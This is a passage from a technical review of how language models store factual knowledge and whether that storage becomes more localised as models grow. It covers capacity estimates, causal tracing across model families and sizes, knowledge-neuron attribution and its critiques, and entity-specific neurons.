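Under this theory, a fact takes a constant number of parameters, $C$, so its share of the model halves whenever the model doubles in size. However, the theory assumes that $C$ is constant, and it does not require those parameters to be near one another.

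The evidence for the theory is mixed. Michaud and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 500 neurons on 500 small problems that differed in frequency. Wider networks solved more of the problems, roughly in order of frequency, and each problem had an approximate size below which networks failed at it. In the Pythia language models, predictions for a few tokens improved just as abruptly, but most improved at several sizes. If the theory is right, most predictions must depend on several quanta. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. All of this evidence concerns the loss, not where the quanta are located in the weights. Michaud and colleagues note that a larger model might learn different things from a smaller one, rather than the same things plus more.

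Feature splitting is one way that could happen. A small model might have a single feature for capital cities. A larger model might replace it with separate features for European and Asian capitals, and a still larger one might have a feature for Paris. In the quantisation model, a larger model would instead keep the quantum for capital cities and add others.

The two ideas lead to opposite predictions about broad categories. If quanta accumulate, a neuron that detects capital cities in a small model should have a counterpart in a large one. If features split, the large model needs several neurons to detect capital cities, although it may need only one to detect Paris, for which the small model had to combine several. Knowledge would then appear to become more distributed with size in an experiment on categories, but more localised in an experiment on individual cities.

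| Account | Components per fact or feature as the model grows | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition disappears because the number of features is fixed | Falls towards one neuron | Falls |
| Superposition persists, with each feature spread across a whole layer | Rises with width | Unchanged |
| Quantisation, with a fixed cost in parameters | Unchanged | Falls |
| Feature splitting | Falls for a single entity, rises for a broad category | Falls for a single entity, unclear for a category |

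A falling share fits most of these accounts, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. The count separates them better.

### How many facts fit into a model

A model's capacity limits how much room each fact can take up. To measure capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of 10,000 to 10 million invented people in *Physics of Language Models*. They chose each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer at random, so a model could not guess them. Apart from the name, one person's details contain 47.6 bits of information. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters and calculated from the loss how many bits each had learned.

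After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. After 100 exposures, the limit was about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, one biography takes up the equivalent of about 24 parameters on average. This average doesn't show where the biography is stored, since it could occupy 24 particular weights or slightly change every weight in the model.

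Later estimates vary. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models trained on random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for small transformers that memorised random labels. All three studies still found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate, based on this relationship, that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, in 100 passes through the data.

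Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies trained their models too little to reach the real limit. The team tuned the training settings for each dataset, allowed up to 40,000 exposures, and looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorise every fact in random datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

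This result does not carry over directly to language models. Basareh and colleagues gave every entity its own token, so the embedding table, which holds one vector per token, grew with the dataset. Random facts cannot be compressed, and the rest of the model grew too slowly to store them, so the table must eventually hold most of the information as the dataset grows. Storage would then be partly localised by entity, because each entity has its own row in the table. A language model's vocabulary is fixed and has no row for the Space Needle, so the model has to assemble information about it in its layers.

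### Storage with and without MLP blocks

On the usual account of recall, a model stores facts mainly in its MLP blocks. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether storage needs these blocks by training some models with MLP blocks a quarter of the normal size and others with none. After 1,000 exposures, both kinds stored about as many bits per parameter as the standard design. The models without MLP blocks stored facts in their attention weights. At the same width and depth, such a model has far fewer parameters than the standard design, so it stores less in total.

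With 100 exposures, shrinking the MLP blocks still made little difference, but removing them cut capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5. MLP blocks therefore seem to help a model learn facts quickly, though attention can store facts without them. The experiment doesn't show how much attention stores when MLP blocks are present, because the models without them were trained that way from the start.

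A mathematical result supports the same conclusion. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied a one-layer transformer that must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the matching answer. They proved that it can answer every question correctly if either its attention parameters or its MLP parameters grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts, and that the facts can also be stored partly in each.

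Their proof stores the facts in a weight matrix as a sum:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$$

Here $e_x$ is the vector for input $x$, and $u_{f(x)}$ is the vector for its answer. Multiplying $W$ by $e_x$ gives the vector for the right answer plus interference from all the other facts. The interference is small because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Each fact contributes to almost every entry of the matrix.

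In a perfectly localised version, every input and every answer would have its own coordinate, and each fact would occupy one weight. A matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns could then hold only $d$ facts. With overlapping vectors, the number it can hold grows almost in proportion to $d^2$, so doubling the width roughly quadruples it. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect distributed storage in a model that holds nearly as many facts as it can. It does not show that language models store facts this way, because the proof uses fixed random vectors, and a trained model can adjust its vectors to suit the facts.

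Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for where their models stored the biographies, and report that removing the last layer of a model near its capacity could destroy much more than that layer's proportional share of the knowledge, but they give no figures. This could happen because facts are spread over several layers, or because removing the last layer damages the model's ability to express facts stored in earlier ones.

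"Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" concludes that storage is "not-so-redundant". The models it tested kept their full capacity when each parameter had only 8 bits, so the facts took up about a quarter of the theoretical maximum. That is compact, but it does not rule out duplicates in the remaining space. Real models may also be much further from full. When seven eighths of the training text was other random biographies, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when the models saw each useful fact 100 times. Redundancy could therefore be common in models trained on web text even if it is rare in models trained only on facts.

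A model can also use far more of its parameters to store facts than to recall any one of them. Allen-Zhu and Li trained mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts per layer, which used 8.8 per cent of their parameters for any one token. Capacity per parameter, counting all experts, fell by a factor of only 1.3. The facts as a whole must therefore have occupied most of the experts, although recalling each fact involved only a few.

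### Recall as a function of size and frequency

*Predictable Confabulations* applies similar reasoning to existing language models. The study asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether the references were real and accurate, and another model judged their relevance. The main analysis covers 16 dense models (those without experts) from four families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their scores, between 0 and 1, followed

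$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, used as a stand-in for its frequency in the training data, and $\gamma$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Size and frequency together explain 60 per cent of the variance, of which size alone explains 42 per cent. By these coefficients, making a model ten times larger improves recall about as much as choosing a topic with some 1,600 times as many publications.

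The larger models recalled less-cited references correctly. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. The quantisation model, in which each fact has its own parameters, predicts this longer tail. But the study motivates its curve with superposition, in which all facts share the same dimensions. In that account, frequent mentions strengthen a fact's signal, larger models have less interference, and a model recalls a fact when its signal exceeds the interference. The data fit both accounts, which disagree about localisation.

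The law also covers only one kind of fact, and models of equal size differed in quality by up to 0.23. The study is observational, and newer models tend to differ from older ones in both size and training data.

Capacity measurements don't show where a model stores facts. They divide the information in the model by its number of parameters, and the result is the same whether each parameter serves one fact or thousands. Deleting weights at random would distinguish these cases. If each fact had its own weights, deleting 1 per cent of the model's weights would damage a small fraction of the facts and leave the rest untouched. If every fact were spread over all the weights, the same deletion would weaken every fact slightly, and the model might still answer every question correctly.

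## Causal tracing across model sizes

Causal tracing, unlike capacity measurements, can identify particular parts of a model. Since Meng and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 XL, researchers have used it on models ranging from GPT-2 small to mixture-of-experts models with tens of billions of parameters. Hardly any of these studies were designed to compare model sizes, so the evidence about scale comes mostly from comparing traces made for other purposes.

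### The three runs

Causal tracing runs the same prompt through the model three times. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher records every internal state and the probability of "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, which obscures the subject but leaves the relation intact. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but overwrites the state at one token and one layer with its clean value, then lets the remaining layers compute as usual.

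The indirect effect of the state at token $i$ and layer $l$ is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of the right answer $o$:

$$\mathrm{IE}(i,l) = P_{\text{restored}(i,l)}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The total effect, $P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$, is the gap that restoring a state can close. The Space Needle prompt has seven tokens and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so there are 336 states to restore, one at a time. Researchers trace MLP blocks and attention the same way, but restore only what each adds, usually over a window of neighbouring layers.

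### The early and late sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL can state correctly. They had the model continue prompts from CounterFact, kept the continuations in which the right answer appeared before any other capitalised word, and used the text before the answer as the new prompt. They repeated each corrupted run with ten samples of noise. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.

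Restoring a single state could recover almost half of that loss. Away from the end of the prompt, the largest average effect was 8.7 points, from restoring the last token of the subject at layer 15 (counting from 0). That layer is 31 per cent of the way through the model, in a region the paper calls the early site. The effect there comes mainly from MLP blocks. Restoring the best window of ten MLP blocks, centred on layer 17, recovered about a third of the loss, while restoring attention at the same token recovered less than a tenth.

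The late site lies at the last token of the prompt. Attention matters most there, and its effect peaks around layer 32, 67 per cent of the way through the model. Some late site is inevitable because the final state of the last token determines the model's answer, so the new finding was the early site.

Restoring an early state might bring back the answer because the state already contains "Seattle", or because it identifies the Space Needle and later layers look up the city. To separate these possibilities, Meng and colleagues restored a state while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, so they had depended on later MLP blocks, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention at its corrupted values instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers. Recall therefore depends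 on how the MLP blocks in the middle layers process the subject.

### Information carried and information stored

This is still a finding about recall. A restored state contains everything that earlier layers have written to the residual stream at that token, so Hase and colleagues treat the tracing effect as an estimate of how much information the restored states contain. A large effect shows that this information is enough to produce the answer when the rest of the prompt is intact, but not which weights supplied it. Holding an MLP block at its corrupted output disables everything the block does at that token. This may include joining "Space", "Need" and "le" into one name, which the model must do to recall any fact about the building.

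The residual stream also makes it hard to tell from a trace of whole states how many layers contribute to recalling a fact. Once a layer has written the city into the subject's vector, later states at that token carry it too unless something removes it, and restoring any of them can bring back the answer. A single layer can therefore produce a wide band of effective states. This is less of a problem when tracing MLP blocks, because each block's contribution excludes what earlier blocks wrote.

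### One average site or many separate ones

In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that, for a typical fact, restoring some window of MLP blocks nearly restored the original prediction. With the best window for each fact, the average probability of the right answer rises to 23.6 per cent, which closes about 82 per cent of the gap. The best location common to all facts closes 35 per cent of the gap. Part of this difference comes from selection, since the best of several hundred noisy measurements will always exceed the measurement at a fixed place. But the attention results have the same bias and show a smaller difference, with 59 per cent of the gap closed by the best window for each fact and 43 per cent at the best common location. This suggests that the location of the MLP effect varies more between facts than that of the attention effect.

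Some of the variation is in which token matters most. When GPT-2 XL recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and the last word of the name matters little. When it predicts where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token is "Madame", so the model may be relying on the French title rather than recalling a fact about her.

Averaging over facts that depend on different layers can distort a comparison of model sizes. Suppose each fact depends on a single layer, and the facts are spread evenly over ten neighbouring layers. The average profile is then ten layers wide and a tenth as high as the profile of any one fact. If the facts in a larger model were spread over twenty layers, its average profile would be wider and lower, and recall would appear more distributed even though every fact still depended on one layer.

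### From 334 million to 20 billion parameters

Meng and colleagues also traced two smaller versions of GPT-2 and two larger models from the research group EleutherAI. For the larger models, they reused the GPT-2 XL prompts and dropped those where the larger model predicted a different word. All five models had an early site at the subject's last token with a strong MLP effect.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Difference from the GPT-2 XL trace |
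|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 334 million | 24 | Peak in different layers |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 36 | Peak in different layers |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | – |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 28 | Stronger attention effect in the first layers, at the subject's last token |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 44 | The same attention effect, and negative effects at earlier subject tokens |

The kind of component and the token therefore stay the same over a sixtyfold range of sizes. It is unclear whether the site becomes narrower. For models other than GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues published the traces only as plots, without numbers for the depth, width or height of the peak, and they calculated no measure of concentration. They noted that the peak lies in different layers in different models and that some effects are stronger in the largest one. In GPT-NeoX, for example, restoring a subject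 token other than the last lowered the probability of the right answer, while in the smaller models it had little effect. Stronger effects could come from a larger gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so they are not evidence of sharper localisation.

The attention effect in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX shows how hard it is to isolate the role of model size. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention might store more facts in these models. They also suggested that models with fewer layers have to combine the words of a name within a layer or two, which would concentrate the effect. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* favours the second explanation, because holding attention at its corrupted values in GPT-J made little difference to recall.

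Later evidence counts against a simple effect of depth. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* reports no clear early attention effect in GPT-2 Small (12 layers), GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) or LLaMA-3.2-3B (28 layers), but does report one in GPT-2 Large (36 layers).

### One prompt in six Pythia models

The most direct attempt to relate tracing to depth is by Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They argue that most layers do similar work and reduce error by averaging, so a deeper model should have more layers for each step of recall. To test this, they traced six Pythia models, from 70 million parameters and 6 layers to 12 billion parameters and 36 layers. They used one prompt, about the Space Needle, and the same noise sample for every restoration in a model.

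Only Pythia-12B gave a usable trace. The five smaller models assigned "Seattle" a negligible probability even in the clean run, so there was almost nothing to restore. In Pythia-12B, restoring the state at any of the three subject tokens recovered much of the probability of "Seattle" in one group of layers, and restoring the state at "downtown" did so in a later group.

Liu and colleagues then compared this trace with the published traces for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and judged that the number of layers in each group grows roughly in proportion to the model's depth. If so, recall involves more layers in deeper models, but roughly the same share of the model's layers.

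This is weak evidence for a claim about scale. Liu and colleagues did not report measured widths for the sites, so the judgement relies on reading plots by eye. The four models have between 28 and 48 layers, less than a twofold range, and they differ in design and training data. GPT-2 XL has the most layers but the fewest parameters, so even an exact relation between site width and number of layers would not be a relation with parameter count. The Pythia trace comes from a single prompt, while the GPT-J and GPT-NeoX traces are averaged over many facts, which can itself widen a site.

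Proportional growth would also have a simpler explanation. Every model might write the city into the subject's vector a third of the way through its layers and copy it to the end of the prompt two thirds of the way through. The states in between would then carry the city across about 9 layers in GPT-J and 16 in GPT-2 XL, even if a single layer had written it in each model.

Liu and colleagues have a separate argument for redundancy. Within each group in Pythia-12B, the recovered probability rises and falls from layer to layer. They would expect it to stay level if one layer supplied the information and the rest only carried it, so they conclude that several layers hold noisy copies of similar knowledge. That is possible, but with one prompt and one sample of noise, the fluctuations could just as well come from how the remaining corrupted tokens happen to interfere at different layers.

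### Differences between model families

Comparisons across model families suggest that design and training can matter as much as size. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* covers 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. In most GPT and LLaMA models, the largest effects at the subject's last token came from early MLP blocks. In Qwen models, early attention also had a large effect, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B it exceeded that of the MLP blocks. DeepSeek's distilled models, which are Qwen and LLaMA models trained further on DeepSeek's outputs, mostly followed the pattern of their original models.

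The study found no steady trend with size within model families. The attention and MLP effects were spread fairly evenly over the layers in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but not in GPT-2 small or GPT-2 Large. GPT-2 Large is between Medium and XL in size, which suggests that concentration does not depend mainly on the number of parameters. In the Qwen family, the attention effect was concentrated in particular layers across models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

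However, the result for Qwen depends on the intervention. A second experiment restored a state but held one component at its corrupted value, at the layer where that component's effect was most concentrated. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, holding an MLP block at its corrupted value removed 84 per cent of the traced effect, while holding attention removed only 8 per cent. By this test, MLP blocks matter far more than attention, as they do in GPT-2 XL, where the figures were 70 and 31 per cent.

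The study attributes the conflict to the fact that information can take other routes when one attention layer is blocked. A third experiment therefore set the output of five consecutive layers to zero and measured how many words related to the subject the model could still produce. Zeroing early attention layers did substantial damage in most Qwen models, but also in LLaMA-3.2-3B, while the 1-billion and 8-billion LLaMA models depended on early MLP blocks. Zeroing five layers is a severe intervention, and it may impair the processing of the subject's name as well as the recall of facts about the subject.

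No single design choice accounted for the differences. The Qwen pattern persisted when every subject was a single token, so it does not arise only from joining the pieces of a name. The width of the MLP blocks, the number of heads and the size of the vocabulary did not separate the two groups of models either. In both LLaMA and Qwen, several heads use one set of key and value matrices, so this design does not determine whether tracing points to attention or to MLP blocks. It may affect how many heads recall depends on, as Venkatesh argues.

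Multilingual models vary further. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) traced three of them, using windows that covered 12 per cent of each model's layers to avoid the bias of a fixed window. EuroLLM, with 9 billion parameters, had the early MLP site. In mT5, a 3.7-billion-parameter model that processes the prompt in a separate encoder, the site stretched across every encoder layer. XGLM, with 7.5 billion parameters, had no early MLP site, even for English prompts. At the late site, both MLP blocks and attention were important in all three models, whereas attention dominates there in GPT-2 XL.

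XGLM is about the size of GPT-J, so models of similar size can differ in whether tracing finds an early site. In EuroLLM, the results also depended on how Fierro and colleagues measured effects. Attention at the subject's last token seemed more important than MLP blocks at the prompt's last token when they used probabilities, but not when they used logits.

### Single experts in mixture-of-experts models

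Lu and colleagues restored whole layers and single experts at the last token of the prompt, so their results concern the late site and not the subject's last token. They used 128 facts per model to choose a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test the choice.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring layer 44 of 48 had the largest effect, raising the right answer's logit relative to a wrong one by 0.90. The next largest effect was 0.59. In Mixtral-8x7B, by contrast, several middle layers had similar effects, including 0.50 for layer 21 and 0.46 for layer 19.

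The expert that supplied about half of the effect in Qwen3 is number 69 of the 128 in its layer. It contributed the most of the eight active experts for 53 of 115 facts. Transferring its clean output from a different fact had almost no effect, so the output carries information specific to the fact, but restoring this expert alone never made the right answer the model's top prediction.

Its effect also varied with the relation, averaging 1.24 for facts about the region that contains a place and 0.02 for facts about genres, although each average rests on only six or seven facts. The expert therefore looks more like a partial specialist than a general site of recall. Lu and colleagues state that their experiment does not identify where knowledge is stored. They also caution that the contrast with Mixtral may not come from having more and smaller experts, because the two models differ in many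 other ways.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, located experts without adding noise. They asked Qwen3-30B-A3B and the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air the same factual questions in many languages. For each question, they looked for experts that the model used more in the languages where it answered correctly than in those where it failed. They then switched off these experts, about 20 out of 6,000, and asked again. In more than 40 per cent of cases, the model no longer gave the right answer.

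For those questions, recall needed very few experts, only about 0.3 per cent of the total. The other answers survived, either because the model could recall the knowledge by other routes or because the method had missed the important experts. Bandarkar and colleagues think their results suggest that knowledge in these models is redundant and widely dispersed. Their method works only for facts that a model recalls in some languages and not in others. They expect such facts to be more fragile than well-known ones, so the success rate probably overstates how localised common knowledge is.

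### Diffusion models with the same number of layers

Park and Jo held size and depth constant by tracing Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B alongside two matching masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. In all four, the main early site was in the MLP blocks of the early to middle layers, at the subject's last token. Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B had a secondary attention effect in the early layers. This agrees with the evidence that early attention matters in Qwen models, but not with the view that it matters more than the MLP blocks.

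Park and Jo checked the location in the diffusion models by setting windows of MLP blocks to zero and, separately, by using gradients to estimate how sensitive the answer was to each block. In every case, the resulting ranking of layers correlated with the ranking from tracing at 0.90 or higher.

Dream's peak, like LLaDA's, was lower and broader than its counterpart's. At matched confidence, it was 41 to 72 per cent as high as Qwen2.5-7B's. This comparison is more informative than that of LLaDA with Llama because Dream started with Qwen2.5's weights and was then trained to fill in blanks.

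The direction of attention may explain some of the difference. In an ordinary language model, the last token of a subject is the first position with access to the whole name. In a diffusion model, every token can draw on the whole prompt, so several positions could hold the same information about the subject, and restoring one of them would recover less. In a further comparison of six models, only a diffusion model with 355 million parameters had its peak at the first subject token.

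Dream has the same number of layers and roughly the same number of parameters as Qwen2.5-7B, so further training with a different objective was enough to lower the peak by 28 to 59 per cent. A similar difference between a small model and a large one would be weak evidence that size caused it, unless both were trained on the same data in the same way.

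## Knowledge neurons: crediting single neurons with facts

Causal tracing locates recall in a layer or a window of layers, and each layer contains thousands of neurons. Attribution methods score every MLP neuron for its contribution to one answer, and the highest-scoring neurons count as that fact's knowledge neurons. If the scores are accurate, counting these neurons in models of different sizes should show whether facts become more localised.

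### How the method selects neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and the method. They worked on BERT-base, which fills in a blank using the words on both sides. The model has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in all. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, a prompt might be "The capital of Ireland is ___". The method scores the neurons at the position of the blank.

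Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the right answer when a neuron's activation has the value $w$. The method raises the activation from 0 to its normal value $\bar{w}$ and adds up the resulting changes in probability:

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

This is a version of integrated gradients, an older technique for explaining neural networks. In practice, a sum of 20 steps replaces the integral.

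If only one neuron changes, the integral is $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the probability lost by switching that neuron off. A neuron with a perfect backup would then score zero. But Dai and colleagues needed only 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, far too little time to test 36,864 neurons one by one. Their program presumably scales many neurons together, in which case neurons that back each other up split the score.

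For each prompt, the method keeps the neurons whose scores exceed 20 per cent of the highest. Some of these may respond to the prompt's grammar or vocabulary rather than the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated the search with different wordings of each fact, almost nine on average, and kept the neurons that passed in more than 70 per cent of them. The wordings came from the ParaRel dataset, which provided 27,738 facts across 34 relations. For each relation, they adjusted the 70 per cent threshold in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons was between two and five.

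The result was 4.13 neurons per fact, or 0.011 per cent of BERT's MLP neurons. Adjusting the thresholds largely determined this number in advance. The same procedure would return between two and five neurons in a model a hundred times larger, so the count can't be used to tell whether localisation changes with scale unless the thresholds stay fixed.

### What the neurons do in BERT

The stronger evidence comes from changing the neurons' activations. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. As a control, Dai and colleagues zeroed a similar number of neurons chosen by how active they were, which lowered the probability by only 1.5 per cent. Attribution therefore finds neurons that affect the answer. But the changes are relative, so a probability of 0.50 would fall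 only to about 0.36, and most of the support for the answer must come from elsewhere.

The neurons were also fairly specific. Two facts with different relations shared 0.09 knowledge neurons on average, while two facts with the same relation shared 1.23, so some of the neurons probably represent the relation. The method found two neurons for the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Among web sentences that mention both places, those calling Dublin the capital activated these neurons most, and one that called it an iconic destination in Ireland activated them much less.

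Most of the knowledge neurons were in BERT's upper layers, well above the early site that researchers find with causal tracing in GPT-style models. That site lies at the subject's last token, but Dai and colleagues scored only the neurons at the blank, where the model produces its answer. Knowledge neurons could therefore be part of the last step of recall even if the model stores the fact much earlier.

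### Several sets of neurons for one fact

Giving each fact a single neuron count assumes that its neurons work as one group. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes facts that separate sets of neurons can each support. Suppose that attribution finds ten neurons for a fact, and that they include two such sets. The model then loses the fact only when both sets are inactive. The paper calls such neurons degenerate, a term from biology for different structures that can perform the same function.

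Set A may also support a second fact, and set B a third. Switching off A would then damage the second fact but leave the shared one intact, so a researcher who tested only the shared fact would wrongly conclude that A does nothing.

The first study looked for degenerate pairs of neurons. Expressing a fact may take more than two neurons, so *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) looks for larger degenerate sets and uses the weights between neurons to examine how each set is connected.

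Degeneracy makes the number of neurons per fact ambiguous. If either of two separate sets of three neurons is enough, the fact has six knowledge neurons but needs only three. A larger model might add a third set of three, which would make the fact more distributed if we count all nine neurons, but not if we count only the three it needs. The search also starts from neurons that attribution has already credited, so it can miss backups that become active only after an ablation.

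### The same fact in different words

The paraphrase filter removes neurons that only a few wordings use. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, examined how common such neurons are. They located neurons separately for each wording of 27,610 ParaRel facts and calculated a consistency score for each fact:

$$CS = \frac{\text{neurons credited for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons credited for any wording}}$$

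They called a fact inconsistent if its score was below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, fewer than one in ten of an inconsistent fact's neurons recurred in even a second wording. They repeated the analysis with three attribution methods, and the table gives the percentage of facts that were inconsistent under all three.

| Model | Fixed threshold of 0.1 | Threshold fitted to each model |
|---|---|---|
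| GPT-2 | 42% | 53% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 55% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 77% | 70% |

A statistical procedure fits a threshold to each model by dividing its scores into two groups. The fitted thresholds range from about 0.08 for LLaMA-3 to 0.17 for LLaMA-2, so only the fixed threshold applies the same cutoff to every model.

With the fixed threshold, the neurons depend more on wording in each successive model, but size is unlikely to be the main reason. LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B are almost the same size but differ by 22 percentage points. GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B differ by only 13 points, although even the largest GPT-2 has less than a quarter of LLaMA-2-7B's parameters.

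The remaining facts were not very consistent either. Their average scores with Dai and colleagues' attribution method were between 0.16 and 0.21, so about four in five of their neurons appeared for only one wording.

An erasure test supports the finding. Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons credited with a fact under one wording. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA-3-8B, the erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. Zeroing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40, but doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. The same erasure tripled GPT-2's perplexity. A set of neurons large enough to cover every wording therefore includes many that the model needs for other purposes.

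Chen and colleagues conclude that knowledge neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which ones the model uses. When they weakened the strongest attention scores, activations fell in the neurons associated with the query but changed little in other neurons.

Each set of neurons might hold its own copy of the fact. Or the model might store the fact once, at an earlier layer, and use different neurons near the output to express it after different prompts. Attribution cannot distinguish these cases because it measures only a neuron's influence on the answer.

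### Neurons for grammar

Niu and colleagues make the related criticism that the neurons record which words tend to occur together. Their evidence includes two BERT neurons, one for singular and one for plural. They ran the knowledge-neuron search on 1,000 sentence contexts for each of 283 determiner-noun pairs. The search identified the plural neuron for every pair with "these" or "those" and for no pair with "this" or "that". By the usual criteria, grammatical number is better localised than most facts.

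Switching off the plural neuron lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "several" and "both". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often comes before a plural. The neuron therefore seems to reflect common usage as well as the grammatical rule. Suppressing the neurons had little effect on accuracy, reducing the share of correct choices by at most 5.2 percentage points across four versions of the test.

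The method could still find facts even though it also finds grammar, since a model could represent both in similar neurons. The small effect on the model's choices is a more serious problem, because a neuron can influence the probabilities in a consistent, interpretable way even when the rest of the model has enough information to give the right answer without it.

### Neurons that recur across facts

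Attribution may also pick out neurons that influence almost every prediction. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the method to 20 factual prompts in GPT-2 small, scoring only the 3,072 MLP neurons in the last layer. Eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Neurons that stored particular facts should not recur for answers as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter".

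Balogh had identified 27 neurons in this layer whose activity tracks how predictable the next word is, and called them routing neurons. On average, 7.3 of a prompt's top 20 neurons by attribution belonged to this group, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Balogh acknowledges that this comparison exaggerates the overlap, because attribution selects influential neurons and routing neurons are influential by definition.

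Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts and fell for only one. Balogh attributes this to the neurons promoting common words such as "the" and "in", which compete with the answer, while attention supplies the fact itself. In a separate test on 160 factual prompts, the layer's other neurons ranked the right answer in their top ten for only 18, and for none of the 15 prompts about capitals.

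The rise in probability is hard to reconcile with the attribution formula, because a high positive score means that zeroing the neuron alone lowers the probability. The ranking may have included large negative scores, or the neurons may behave differently as a group. Either way, a high rank does not show that a neuron stores the fact.

This result covers one layer of one small model, and under the usual account of recall, that layer is the least likely to store facts. The result may not apply to BERT, where Dai and colleagues found that facts with different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons. Balogh leaves that question open. He predicts the same arrangement in the last layer of deeper models but has not tested this.

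### Entity cells

Yona and colleagues searched for neurons at the other end of the process, where the model reads the subject's name. They used prompts about many attributes of one person or place, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. After standardising the activations against 399 general prompts, they ranked the neurons by

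$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The score favours neurons that respond strongly and steadily to the entity's name. It does not use the model's answer, so a neuron cannot rank highly just because it influences many outputs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99 per cent of the 200 entities. One such neuron, called an entity cell, is about 0.0002 per cent of the model's MLP neurons.

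The suppression test reverses a cell's output instead of removing it, so it may also cancel information about the entity that other neurons supply. The selective loss of knowledge about 131 entities therefore shows that the cell's output matters, but not that the cell is the only source of that knowledge.

A second test worked in the opposite direction. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of many entities, and activated one entity's cell. They used 109 questions for which the right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens when the name was present. Activating the right cell put the answer back among the top five for 63.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 1.8 per cent for another entity's cell. They chose the best activation strength for each entity from a wide range, which made the test easier to pass.

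The Obama neuron also ranked first for most misspellings of his name, and the Paris neuron for the city's name in several scripts, so these neurons respond to more than a particular string of letters. But some respond to more than one entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same neuron, and so do Japan and the Empire of Japan.

The results were much weaker in other model families:

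| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, of 200 | Of these, cells that also passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
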